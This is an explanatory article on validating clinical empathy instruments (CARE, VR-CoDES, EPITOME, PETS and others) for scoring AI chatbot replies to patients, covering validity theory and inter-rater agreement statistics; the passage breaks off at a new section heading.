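# Measuring empathy in AI dialogue with validated clinical assessment instruments

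## Empathy ratings in medicine and what it means to validate them

Empathy rating means scoring how well one person shows another that they understand and care about what the other feels. In medicine it happens mostly in examinations, where schools have for decades scored students on how they talk to patients as well as on what they know. Chatbots now answer patients too, and researchers score their replies for empathy, often using a single question written for the study or a second language model as the rater. These scores are easy to collect, but showing that they measure empathy is harder, and medical education has worked on that problem for much longer than AI research has.

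The empathy of a reply to a patient can be assessed in several ways. For example, a woman writes to her clinic's message service that she has found a lump in her breast, that the scan is on Thursday and that she hasn't slept since the weekend. The person replying says that waiting with that on your mind sounds exhausting, tells her that most breast lumps turn out to be harmless, and offers to go through what will happen on Thursday. The writer of the reply can assess its empathy by recalling what they felt or meant. The patient can say whether she felt understood. An observer who reads the exchange but took no part in it can judge what the reply conveys. A coder can mark each place where the patient hinted at distress and record whether the reply responded to it, without making an overall judgement.

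The four measures can differ so much that a student near the top by one could easily land in the middle by another. Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, collected all four for the same 56 encounters between Geneva medical students and people trained to play patients. The students' ratings of their own empathy barely correlated with the patients' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.16, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation) or an observer's (0.18). Patients and observer agreed moderately, at 0.44, though the patients gave higher ratings, averaging 7.4 out of 10 against the observer's 5.9. The coded score for empathic responses correlated 0.56 with the observer's overall rating and only 0.27 with the patients'. That gap may be partly because the observer had also worked on the coding.

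### What the word covers

Researchers commonly split empathy into three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding another person's perspective and feelings. Affective empathy is being emotionally sensitive to that person and concerned for them. Behavioural empathy is expressing understanding, respect and support through words, tone and gestures.

Medicine has not settled whether empathy requires a doctor to feel the patient's emotions. Hojat's definition, which *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy* restates, makes empathy in patient care mainly cognitive. The doctor understands the patient's suffering without having to feel it, can communicate that understanding, and intends to help. *Empathy in patient care* presents a broader definition from Finset, which requires the clinician to notice, feel and respond to emotions.

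Much of this dispute does not matter for rating a chatbot's reply, because the rater has only the text and cannot tell from it whether a language model has feelings or intentions. Researchers could try giving the model a self-report questionnaire, as psychologists do with people. *Empathy AI in healthcare* (2025) describes such an attempt with ChatGPT and Claude. Given items from a 40-item empathy questionnaire for people, the models responded with disclaimers about empathy in AI, and when the prompts were reworded, they listed steps to follow. Answers that change this much with the phrasing are poor evidence of a trait. The Geneva students' self-ratings suggest that even a completed questionnaire would have revealed little about how the replies come across.

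Evaluators of AI can study empathic communication, which is words and behaviour that show understanding of and concern for another person's feelings, whatever lies behind them. Observers and coders judge what a reply conveys, and patients report what they perceive. The same is true when people watch a doctor. Hepner and colleagues note that an outside observer rates the conveyance of empathy more than the experience of it.

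In Geneva, the observer's overall rating correlated more strongly with non-verbal behaviour (0.66 to 0.68) than with coded verbal empathy, but text chat has no posture, head movement or tone of voice. According to *Digital clinical empathy in a live chat*, a professional writing to a patient can still understand and acknowledge the patient's emotional state, communicate that understanding, and act on it.

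### The OSCE and its score sheets

Much of what medicine knows about scoring empathy comes from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students complete a different task at each of a series of timed stations and receive a score for each. At many stations, they talk to a simulated patient (SP), also called a standardized patient, who is trained to play a patient in a standard way and often rates the student afterwards. The Geneva SPs had two hours of training before each examination, which focused especially on how many hints of worry to give and how to voice them. Students' scores would not be comparable if one student met a frightened patient and the next a calm one.

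Medical schools use formative OSCEs to give students feedback and summative OSCEs to decide whether they pass. *Assessing Communication Skills of Medical Students in Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCE)* (Cömert, Zill and colleagues, 2016) notes that failing a high-stakes examination can prevent a student from graduating.

Raters can score empathy on several kinds of form. On a *global rating*, the rater makes one overall judgement or a few broad ones. *Are different medical school admission tests associated with the outcomes* describes a typical case, an OSCE with four five-point scales that have a verbal description at each end. The first scale covers the response to the patient's feelings and needs. A *multi-item scale* divides empathy into several statements (the doctor understood my concerns, the doctor saw things from my side) and adds up the answers. A *checklist* names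 specific acts, and the examiner ticks those that occurred. For the message about the lump, one item might be whether the reply mentioned the lost sleep.

*Coding of single utterances* is the most laborious of the four. The Geneva coders watched video recordings and marked every "concern", an emotion the patient stated outright, and every "cue", a hint of an unpleasant emotion that called for clarification. They then classified the student's response to each one, separating bare acknowledgement from explicit empathy. In the example, "I haven't slept" is a cue, and the remark about exhaustion responds to it. Unlike a rater who circles a 4, the coder can point to the words behind the score.

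Checklists have weaknesses, although examiners long preferred them to general impressions because they look more objective. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* states that checklists often fail to reveal why a student did badly, but that global ratings are open to subjectivity and bias. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* compared three forms on 144 emergency-care performances. Scores on a nine-item scale correlated 0.85 with a global rating, but checklist scores correlated below 0.2 with each of the other two and had poor reliability. The exact figures may not carry over to empathy, but they show that the choice of form can change who scores highest.

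A high correlation between two rating forms does not necessarily show that they are valid. In Geneva, each rater's single overall score had a correlation of almost 0.9 with the same rater's total on a five-item questionnaire. The two forms may have measured the same thing, but the rater's overall impression may also have influenced every item, which psychologists call the halo effect.

### Reliability and validity

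*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) describes reliability as the consistency of scores across replications, meaning repetitions of the measurement procedure. A replication might use a second rater, the same rater a month later, or another message from another patient, and scores can be consistent across one of these changes but not the others. Classical test theory treats the observed score X as the sum of a true score T and random error E. Reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X. If 70 percent of the variance among scored replies comes from real differences between them, reliability is 0.7.

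Scores can be consistent without measuring empathy. A program that scores each reply by counting its words gives the same result every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but it measures only length. Human raters' scores can agree closely and have the same fault if the raters all favor longer replies.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which was under revision in 2026, defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up what people take test scores to mean when they put them to a particular use. Three American associations in education, psychology and measurement publish the *Standards* jointly, and one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education, calls it the "gold standard" for guidance on testing (*Testing Standards*). By this definition, validity applies to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the questionnaire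 itself. Samuel Messick had already argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, which depends on the respondents and the setting as well as the items.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) uses a blood test to show medical teachers that evidence can support one use of a test but not another. The prostate-specific antigen test is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because antigen levels are often raised in healthy men and this leads to needless biopsies, but it remains useful for following patients after treatment.

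Messick names two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the measure leaves out part of what it claims to cover (the "construct"). An empathy score would do this if it reflected sympathetic phrases but not whether the reply showed an understanding of the problem. In construct-irrelevant variance, factors outside the construct affect the score, such as spelling, medical accuracy or length. Messick warns that what counts as relevant can be contentious. For example, a longer reply may score higher because it looks like more effort, or because it has room to acknowledge a second worry, which is arguably part of empathy.

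The *Standards* sort the evidence that bears on such questions into five kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What it should show | An example for scores of clinic messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | The items cover the construct and little else | Patients and clinicians check that the items cover both understanding and concern |
| Response process | Raters do what the score assumes they do | Raters think aloud, and their remarks are about the patient's fear and not the layout |
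| Internal structure | Items and raters fit together as the theory predicts | Two raters give the same replies similar scores |
| Relations to other variables | Scores go with what they should, and only that | Scores rise with patients' reports of feeling understood, and not with spelling |
| Consequences | Use of the scores does more good than harm | A clinic picks a chatbot by its score, then checks how its patients fare |

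In this scheme, reliability is one piece of validity evidence, under internal structure. Researchers most readily put off gathering evidence about consequences. A 2026 study of trauma triage, *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, assessed the other four kinds of evidence and deferred this one, on the reasoning that the tool's other properties had to come first. This order is sensible, but it leaves open whether anyone should act on the scores.

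### Validation as an argument

A list of five kinds of evidence doesn't tell a researcher which to collect. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, thought this lack of guidance was the main weakness of the validity literature, because it tempts people to gather whatever evidence is convenient and treat it as sufficient. He proposed that researchers first write down the interpretive argument, meaning every inference and assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion, and then test the steps most likely to fail. The resulting case is the validity argument.

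Medical educators now usually divide the chain into four inferences. *Using Kane’s validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* defines them for simulated examinations. Suppose a rater gives the reply about the lump 4 out of 5, other replies from the same chatbot score just as well, and the clinic adopts the chatbot.

1. **Scoring.** The 4 reflects the empathy the reply conveys, and not its length or polish.
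2. **Generalization.** Other qualified raters, and other messages of the same sort, would have given much the same result.
3. **Extrapolation.** Replies that score well in the test also leave real patients feeling understood.
4. **Decision.** Adopting the chatbot on the strength of the score is a good idea.

Excellent agreement between raters supports part of the second step but not the third or fourth. Kane wrote in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) that more ambitious claims need more support, and that validating an interpretation does not validate a use built on it. The claim that these readers found these replies compassionate needs much less evidence than the claim that this chatbot is more empathic than doctors. Concluding that patients should therefore talk to the chatbot first needs further evidence.

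Some theorists would limit the word "validity" to what a score means and treat its use as a separate matter. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition, which covers both, because tests are designed for a purpose and research should ask whether they are adequate for it. The dispute is mostly about vocabulary for someone choosing a chatbot, who needs to know both what a score means and whether it is adequate for the intended use.

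### Scores made for one study

Here, a validated instrument is a questionnaire or coding scheme with published evidence that its scores support a stated use, with a stated kind of rater and setting. Cook and Hatala point out that the label "validated" by itself means only that someone has collected evidence, which may have been unfavourable. According to *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, such evidence does not "travel" with a tool, so a new population or purpose calls for new evidence.

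An ad hoc rubric is a rating question or set of criteria written for one study, without such evidence. *Empathy AI in healthcare* used one. Thirty people recruited online read replies to nine scenarios, some from healthcare and others from teaching or office life. Each scenario had one reply from ChatGPT, one from Claude and one from a health professional, and participants rated each reply from 1 (not at all compassionate) to 5 (very compassionate). Both chatbots averaged 4.1 and the professionals 2.6. This result is probably sound as a description of how these readers reacted to these replies.

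The paper gives weaker support for its larger claim, that the chatbots' replies are more empathic. It bases content validity on psychological theory and on clinicians' screening of the prompts, which supports the choice of scenarios more than the one-item scale. Longer replies tended to score higher. The recruitment notice gave an estimate of about three minutes for the task, which is under seven seconds for each of the 27 replies. Some raters may well have taken longer, but the design does not show what they were responding to.

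An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score dialogue written by people or by other models. It can score thousands of replies in the time a person needs for a few. Its instructions may be an ad hoc rubric or the wording of a validated instrument. The evidence for a validated instrument came from human raters, so researchers who use one with an LLM judge have to show that the scores mean the same thing when a model produces them. Validity theory developed around examinations for people, but Messick explicitly applied it to any means of summarising observed regularities, including computerised reports and ratings of objects. It therefore also covers a model's score for a chatbot's reply.

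Medicine's own validation work has often lacked rigour. Cömert and colleagues searched for psychometrically tested rating scales that examiners use to assess communication skills in OSCEs. They found eight scales in twelve studies and judged the studies' methods mostly poor. None of the studies reported measurement error, although most of the examinations counted towards students' results. We therefore need to find out both whether empathy scores for AI meet the standard that medical education sets and how far medical education meets it.

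## Choosing an instrument that fits AI dialogue

Researchers designed most empathy instruments for consultations in which the patient and clinician could see and hear each other. Someone evaluating a chatbot has a transcript and often no patient to ask. An instrument fits that situation if a rater can answer every item from the text and the published evidence for the instrument comes from a use similar to the planned one. No well-known instrument fully meets both criteria for a chatbot that answers patients, so in practice the evaluator picks the one that comes closest and then has to address its remaining shortcomings.

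### Instruments from the clinic

The obvious candidate is the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure, which patients fill in about a consultation they have just had. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) lists its ten items: making you feel at ease, letting you tell your story, really listening, being interested in you as a whole person, fully understanding your concerns, showing care and compassion, being positive, explaining things clearly, helping you to take control, and making a plan of action with you. Patients rate each item from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. The last two items reflect the developers' definition of empathy, in which an empathic clinician understands the patient, checks that understanding with them, and acts on it with them in a helpful way.

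Researchers have validated CARE with several groups of doctors and in several languages. In Bikker's study of 774 nurse consultations, the ten items formed a single factor, and the total score correlated 0.54 with overall satisfaction. But 48 percent of patients gave the maximum score of 50, which makes it hard to distinguish a good nurse from a very good one. An acceptably reliable score for one nurse also required ratings from about 60 patients.

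The Jefferson Scale of Patient Perceptions of Physician Empathy (JSPPPE) is shorter. Patients rate five statements from 1 to 7, for a total of 5 to 35. The statements are that their doctor understands their emotions, feelings and concerns; is an understanding doctor; seems concerned about them and their family; asks about what is happening in their daily life; and can view things from their perspective. *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance* (Hojat, Louis and colleagues, 2010) tested the scale by post on 535 outpatients who had each seen their doctor at least twice in three years, so the evidence is about a relationship and not a single conversation. Scores correlated 0.93 with satisfaction. Hojat and colleagues count this in the scale's favour, but a correlation that high also makes it hard to show that the scale measures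 anything besides satisfaction.

The Jefferson self-report scale is a separate 20-item instrument on which clinicians or students describe themselves. A typical item is "I try to think like my patients to render better care". Scores on the scale correlate only weakly with what patients report.

Observers who took no part in the conversation can use the Therapist Empathy Scale. They rate nine items from 1 to 7 over a whole session, for a total of 9 to 63. In *Formality in psychotherapy* (Lee, Chui and colleagues, 2022), trained observers applied it to four sessions from each of 39 therapist–client pairs. Observers need to hear the session because the scale's descriptions include qualities of delivery, such as a soft resonance in the therapist's voice.

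Coders use the Verona Coding Definitions of Emotional Sequences (VR-CoDES) to label single moments in a conversation, which yields counts and sequences rather than an overall score. The scheme separates hinted cues from stated concerns, the same division the Geneva coders used with medical students. *Patient Expression of Emotions and Neurologist Responses in First Multiple Sclerosis Consultations* lists seven types of cue, including vague words for a feeling, metaphors, and remarks about poor sleep, appetite or concentration. The coder then sorts the clinician's response into one of 17 categories. Rey Velasco, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-narrative review of coding tools for healthcare interactions*, explain that the category depends on whether the response refers explicitly to what the patient expressed, and whether it gives the patient room to say more or closes the subject.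 Researchers have also used the scheme to code students' conversations with simulated patients, as in *How Do Medical Students Respond to Emotional Cues and Concerns*.

Other schemes cover communication as a whole. In the Roter Interaction Analysis System (RIAS), a coder assigns every utterance by doctor or patient to one of 29 task-focused categories, such as gathering data and counselling, or 14 socioemotional ones, including empathy, reassurance and social chat. RIAS suits an evaluator who wants to know how much of a chatbot's reply is information and how much is support. According to Rey Velasco and colleagues, though, it does not assess responses to specific questions, so an empathic phrase counts even when it misses what the patient was hinting at.

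Scores from these instruments are not interchangeable. Bennett-Weston, Maltby and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rapid Assessment of Therapeutic Empathy (RATE)* that the Jefferson self-report scale focuses largely on cognitive understanding, CARE on the relationship, and the Therapist Empathy Scale on emotion. A chatbot that explains well but never mentions feelings might score reasonably well on CARE and poorly when observers rate it on the Therapist Empathy Scale.

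### Instruments for text and for machines

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma et al., 2020) presents EPITOME, a scheme developed with clinical psychologists for asynchronous written peer support. It has three parts. *Emotional reactions* express warmth, compassion or concern. *Interpretations* communicate an inferred understanding of the other person's feelings and experiences. *Explorations* ask about feelings and experiences not mentioned in the post. Coders score each part 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong), according to *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025). "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction because it hints at concern without naming an emotion. The instructions for peer supporters in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022) give an example of each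 part: "I feel sorry for you", "This must be terrifying" and "Are you feeling alone right now?"

EPITOME can be used to score text without voice or posture, which is a large advantage for AI dialogue. However, it was designed for replies between strangers on forums such as Reddit, where nobody expects a diagnosis or an appointment.

*Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) adapts the Therapist Empathy Scale into the Empathy Scale for Human–Computer Communication (ESHCC). Observers read a whole conversation and rate ten items from 1 to 7. Nine follow the therapist scale: concern, expressiveness, acknowledging feelings, warmth, attunement to the person's inner world, understanding their way of thinking, understanding their feelings, accepting those feelings, and responsiveness. Observers judge vocabulary and syntax instead of tone of voice. The tenth item,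 fallacy avoidance, gives a higher score to a system that doesn't claim experiences it cannot have had, such as drinking chamomile tea when it can't sleep. Its design makes the ESHCC the closest match to a reader judging a chatbot transcript, but Concannon and Tomalin published it without a validation study and said it needed one.

The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS) has more supporting evidence. Users rate ten statements on sliders from 0 to 100. Six form a factor called emotional responsiveness (for example, "The system considered my mental state") and four form a factor called understanding and trust (for example, "The system understood my needs"). In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) started with 100 statements drawn from interviews with 18 experts. Reviewers cut these to 38, which were then tried out by 324 participants.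 Another 396 helped evaluate the scale.

These participants read, heard or watched scenarios and imagined themselves as the user, rather than using a real system. The empathic versions used to choose the items also had longer scripts than the others, so length may have helped to distinguish them. One of the ten statements is "I trusted the system", but a clinic might prefer to measure trust separately, since people can trust a cold but accurate source. Researchers already use PETS on medical chatbots. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, which used questions from young melanoma survivors, found that all the chatbots scored higher on understanding and trust than on emotional responsiveness, a difference that a single empathy score would have hidden.

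### One exchange, three instruments

The woman with the breast lump might write to a chatbot: "I found a lump in my breast and the scan is on Thursday. I haven't slept since the weekend. I'm scared it's what my mum had." The chatbot might reply: "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Waiting for Thursday on so little sleep must be exhausting. Most breast lumps turn out to be harmless. Would you like me to go through what happens at the scan?"

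In VR-CoDES terms, her message contains a cue (the lost sleep) and a concern (the fear about her mother's illness), though trained coders might disagree on details.

| Part of the reply | VR-CoDES | EPITOME | CARE items it could affect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm so sorry..." | General acknowledgement, tied to neither the cue nor the concern | Emotional reaction: 2 | Showing care and compassion |
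| "...must be exhausting" | Explicit response to the sleep cue that leaves room for more | Interpretation: 2 | Fully understanding your concerns |
| "Most breast lumps..." | Information in answer to the fear, which tends to close the subject | Nothing beyond the 2 already given | Being positive |
| "Would you like me to..." | More information on offer, with no invitation to talk about the fear | Exploration: 0, because the question is not about feelings | Explaining things clearly, if she says yes |

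The VR-CoDES coder records that the chatbot acknowledged the tiredness but not the mention of the mother. The EPITOME scores of 2, 2 and 0 don't show this because EPITOME gives the whole reply one score on each of its three parts, so a good response to one worry can hide the lack of a response to another. Neither scheme gives the chatbot credit for offering to explain the scan, although that may be what she most wants at two in the morning.

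If the last sentence of the reply were changed to "What frightens you most when you think about your mum?", the exploration score would rise from 0 to 2, and the VR-CoDES coder would record an explicit invitation to talk about the fear. The CARE score could rise or fall, because she may feel better understood but would lose the explanation. If two chatbots differed only in this habit, the choice of instrument could therefore determine which one scored higher.

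CARE is also hard to use here because only the patient can fill it in, and some of its items make little sense after one written reply. Concannon and Tomalin quote the full wording of "really listening", which includes not looking at the notes or the computer while the patient talks. "Letting you tell your story" doesn't fit well either, since nobody can interrupt a typed message. "Making a plan of action with you" needs at least one more turn so that the patient can contribute, and perhaps a chatbot that can take actions such as moving the appointment.

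Patients may mark a CARE item "not applicable", and the scorer replaces up to two such gaps with the average of the remaining answers. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* (Brotons de los Reyes, Virumbrales Cancio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers recommend discarding any form with more than two. A form with the items on listening, taking control and the plan all marked "not applicable" would therefore be discarded. A study of single replies could lose many of its forms this way, so CARE is much better suited to conversations of several turns.

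Some of what these instruments cover is lost in text. VR-CoDES coders can record a patient's crying as a cue, and a doctor's silence or murmured "mm-hm" as a response that gives the patient room to say more. None of these has a clear equivalent in a chat window, although emojis and capital letters replace a little of what is lost. Rey Velasco and colleagues reviewed 11 coding tools for healthcare conversations and knew of no validated method for analysing written conversations that don't take place in real time. They thought the existing tools were partly usable, since coders often work from transcripts, but called for studies to test this.

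### What it takes to move an instrument

A questionnaire validated for one use needs a new study before it is put to another, even a similar one. CARE already had good evidence for general practitioners (GPs), and practice nurses work in the same buildings with many of the same patients, but Bikker and colleagues wrote that it would be "scientifically wrong" to assume that it worked for nurses too. Practice nurses mostly do routine reviews of a single chronic disease, so some items might not have applied.

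The best model for moving an instrument to a new medium is the validation of CARE for telephone consultations. Sweeney, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Role of GP empathy on patient-reported outcomes in telephone consultations*, used a 2018 postal survey of 1,023 patients from 12 Scottish practices. Of these, 369 had spoken to a GP by telephone and 654 had seen one in person, so the researchers could run every validation check in both groups.

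On average, 7.9 percent of answers were "not applicable" after a telephone call, compared with 3.9 percent after a visit. For the item "really listening", the figures were 13.8 and 0.8 percent. Patients may have assumed that a doctor on the telephone was listening, or they may have been unable to judge without seeing the doctor's face. Sweeney and colleagues suggest that the item may need changing or removing for telephone use. "Helping you to take control" and "making a plan of action" had high rates in both groups, so the telephone was not the main cause for those items.

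They then examined how the items were related and found that a single factor explained 87 percent of the variance by telephone and 84 percent in person. Finally, they tested whether CARE scores predicted the expected outcomes. In both groups, patients who gave high scores had about six times the odds of feeling more able to cope with their illness compared with those who gave low scores (adjusted odds ratios of 6.4 and 6.2). High scores were also associated with satisfaction and improved symptoms.

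Only 17 percent of the patients who received the survey replied, and ratings clustered near the top in both groups. The outcomes came from the same form as the CARE scores, so a patient who liked the doctor could have rated everything higher. Despite these weaknesses, the item scores showed a problem with "really listening" that an average for the whole questionnaire would have hidden. Anyone using CARE for chat should expect a similar problem with that item.

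A score of 40 can mean different things in two groups even when the factors are similar, so researchers test *measurement invariance* in three steps. Configural invariance means that the same items group together in both groups. Metric invariance means that each item is equally strongly tied to its factor in both. Scalar invariance means that people who perceive the same amount of empathy give the same answers regardless of group, and researchers need it to compare averages. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng et al., 2026) reports all three tests for the translation of PETS from English to Chinese, with 400 participants.

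The Chinese scale passed the tests. Participants in both languages gave empathic systems equivalent ratings, but the Chinese participants rated the unempathic systems substantially higher. Because the scale had passed, this looks more like a real difference in how people perceive an unempathic machine than a translation fault. Without the tests, nobody could have distinguished between the two explanations. During translation, a panel of bilingual experts could not find a satisfying Chinese version of "The system seemed emotionally intelligent", so a second panel had to settle it.

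The 2026 adaptation of CARE for simulated patients shows how to adapt an instrument for a different kind of rater. Several earlier studies had given simulated patients the original version. Brotons de los Reyes and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect this to work, but they tested it anyway. Two specialists drafted a version of the Spanish CARE, five reviewers compared it item by item with the original, five simulated patients tried it out, and the reviewers then settled the final text. One item, the original's "being positive", needed rewording after the trial.

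Eight simulated patients then used the new version to rate 95 medical students. Total scores correlated 0.73 with answers to the question "Is the student empathetic?", which is encouraging but not independent evidence, because the same simulated patient gave both ratings. Only 2 percent of answers were blank or "does not apply", but this understates how often such gaps occurred, because the researchers had already discarded 27 of the 297 forms for having three or more of them. The sample was also too small for a factor analysis. An evaluator who hires actors to chat with a bot could copy the four steps, but would need new evidence that the resulting scale is valid.

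Sometimes the right decision is not to score with an existing instrument. For *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026) asked 45 people to rate written answers to questions from intensive-care patients and their families. Doctors wrote some of the answers, ChatGPT wrote others, and the rest were ChatGPT drafts that doctors had revised. The researchers chose not to score the answers with CARE because it was designed for face-to-face consultations. Instead, the raters read a translation of CARE as guidance and scored empathy on a single scale from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic).

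Kokita and colleagues were right not to report a "CARE score" for text that a bystander had read. But the ad hoc rubric they used instead has less evidence behind it than CARE. Reading CARE beforehand may have given the raters a shared idea of empathy, or each may have taken something different from it.

Researchers who want a single question now have a better starting point in the RATE scale, developed by Bennett-Weston and colleagues. It is one five-point item, with a text version and a version with faces. Among 521 patients, the text version correlated 0.84 with CARE and only 0.14 with a question about clinical neutrality, which is supposed to be distinct from empathy. So far the evidence covers patients rating human practitioners. The observer version, which a study like Kokita's would need, has not yet been validated.

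Most AI evaluations change more at once than any of these. Sweeney and colleagues changed the medium but kept the doctors and the patients. Giving CARE to recruited readers of a chatbot's replies changes the medium, the speaker and the rater together, so if the scores look odd, we can't tell which change is responsible. It would be wiser to validate CARE for written chat with human clinicians first, then introduce the chatbot with the same kind of patients.

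### Whether there is any empathy to measure

A sceptic could argue that clinical scales are valid only when the clinician being rated understands and cares. If a language model does neither, its score is meaningless, however precise.

The objection holds for self-report scales, as the shifting questionnaire answers of ChatGPT and Claude already suggested. Steady answers would be no better, because developers may have trained such systems to answer questions about empathy positively, as Concannon and Tomalin point out. When they asked BlenderBot3, a chatbot made by Meta, whether it was empathetic, it replied that of course it was. A doctor who agrees with "I try to think like my patients" is at least reporting on a habit, even if the report is flattering, but we have no comparable reason to believe a chatbot that picks 7 on the same item.

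This objection applies much less to scales of what patients perceive, because they measure empathic communication, and patients can't observe a doctor's feelings either. Concannon and Tomalin argue that even in people, researchers can estimate actual capacity for empathy only through what others perceive. Some people with psychopathic traits feel little for others but still come across as empathic. If a CARE score meant nothing without real feeling behind it, every doctor's score would be in doubt, because nobody has verified any doctor's feelings.

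The objection still applies to the wording of some items. To agree that "my doctor understands my emotions", a patient must believe that the doctor can understand emotions. Someone convinced that software understands nothing may give an excellent reply a 1, and the score then reflects their opinion of machines. This is why the ESHCC items are worded to say that the system "seems" to understand or "conveys" concern. CARE's "explaining things clearly" doesn't have this problem, but "being interested in you as a whole person" might.

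Instruments also differ in how they treat claims to have feelings. In the Empathic Communication Coding System, another of the tools that Rey Velasco and colleagues reviewed, the highest level is a statement of shared feeling or experience. A doctor could reach it by saying that her own mother had been through the same scan. The same statement from a chatbot would be false, and the fallacy item of the ESHCC is meant to penalize it. Yet the scenarios used to develop PETS included lines like "I know how it feels to..." and "I'm getting angry too..." as examples of an empathic system. Evaluators should decide whether such claims count for or against a chatbot before choosing an instrument, because a company that tunes its product to one of these scales will get different behavior than if it had tuned to another.

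Good CARE scores for a chatbot would show that patients felt understood, but not that the chatbot cared about them. A patient who wants somebody to care about her may reasonably find feeling understood insufficient.

### Matching instrument to purpose

The table gives a starting point for common purposes. Every row except the last still requires some new evidence when the speaker is a machine.

| Purpose | Material and rater | Instrument | Main gap to close |
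| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learn whether patients felt understood by a clinic's chatbot | Chat of several turns, rated by the patient afterwards | CARE, reworded for a chatbot | "Not applicable" rates item by item, factor structure and links to outcomes in chat |
| Ask the same in routine care with one question | Any consultation, rated by the patient | RATE, patient version | Evidence so far covers human practitioners only |
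| Judge an assistant that a patient has used for months | A continuing relationship, rated by the patient | JSPPPE, reworded | Separating empathy from general satisfaction |
| Compare systems from the user's side, in or out of medicine | Any interaction, rated by the user | PETS | Evidence from real use; decide whether trust belongs in the score |
| Test a chatbot with trained actors | Scripted chats, rated by the simulated patient | CARE as adapted for simulated patients | Evidence comes from Spanish-speaking encounters with students |
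| Have outsiders judge whole transcripts | Text conversation, rated by observers | ESHCC | A validation study |
| Score single written replies to distressed people | One post and one reply, rated by coders | EPITOME | Useful information and practical help earn nothing |
| Find which hints of distress a chatbot misses | Transcript, coded moment by moment | VR-CoDES | Rules for text in place of silence, murmurs and crying |
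| See how a chatbot divides its words between information and support | Full conversation, coded by utterance | RIAS | Rules for dividing long written replies into utterances |
| Rate a spoken AI therapy session | Audio or video, rated by trained observers | Therapist Empathy Scale | Whether the descriptions of voice suit synthetic speech |
| Find out how empathic the model itself is | The model's answers about itself | None; the Jefferson self-report scale does not apply | No known way to close it |

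## Measuring agreement between raters and how many ratings are needed

Suppose a rater gives the chatbot's reply about the breast lump 4 out of 5 for empathy. A clinic that wants to use this score needs to know whether another qualified rater would also have given a 4. To judge the chatbot and not only this reply, the clinic also needs to know how many scores to average. Medical schools' results on both questions are easy to misread because researchers report several different statistics as "agreement", and the choice of statistic can change which raters seem to agree best.

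### Three raters and five replies

Say that Ana, Ben and Chloe each score the same five replies from 1 (not empathic) to 5 (very empathic).

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Ben always scores one point below Ana. Chloe matches Ana on three replies, scores one point higher on another, and one point lower on another.

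Percent agreement is the number of identical scores divided by the number of replies, which makes it 0 percent for Ana and Ben and 60 percent for Ana and Chloe. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by luck. Two raters who didn't read the replies, and each gave a 4 to nine in ten at random and a 5 to the rest, would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Chance agreement could easily be this high for a good chatbot, if most of its replies deserve a 4.

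Kappa corrects for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each score. Ana scores 40 percent of the replies as 2 and Ben scores 20 percent as 2, so by chance they would both score 8 percent of the replies as 2. The same calculation for a score of 3 gives another 8 percent. They have no other scores in common, so their chance agreement is 16 percent. Their observed agreement is 0, so kappa is (0 − 0.16) ÷ (1 − 0.16), or −0.19, which means they agree less often than expected by chance. Kappa for Ana and Chloe is 0.38.

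A negative kappa seems harsh on Ana and Ben, who are never more than a point apart. Plain kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Researchers often measure disagreement by squaring the difference between two raters' scores. Ana and Ben differ by 1 on every reply, so their average squared difference is 1. The average expected by chance comes from pairing each of Ana's five scores with each of Ben's, and over those 25 pairs it is 2.6. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the observed average divided by the chance average, which is 1 − 1 ÷ 2.6, or 0.62. For Ana and Chloe, the observed average is 0.4 and the chance average is 1.6, so weighted kappa is 0.75.

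Some researchers weight disagreements by the difference between the two scores instead of its square. Weighted kappa for Ana and Ben then falls from 0.62 to 0.24, even though their scores haven't changed. Readers need to know which weights a study used to interpret its kappa.

### What the intraclass correlation counts as error

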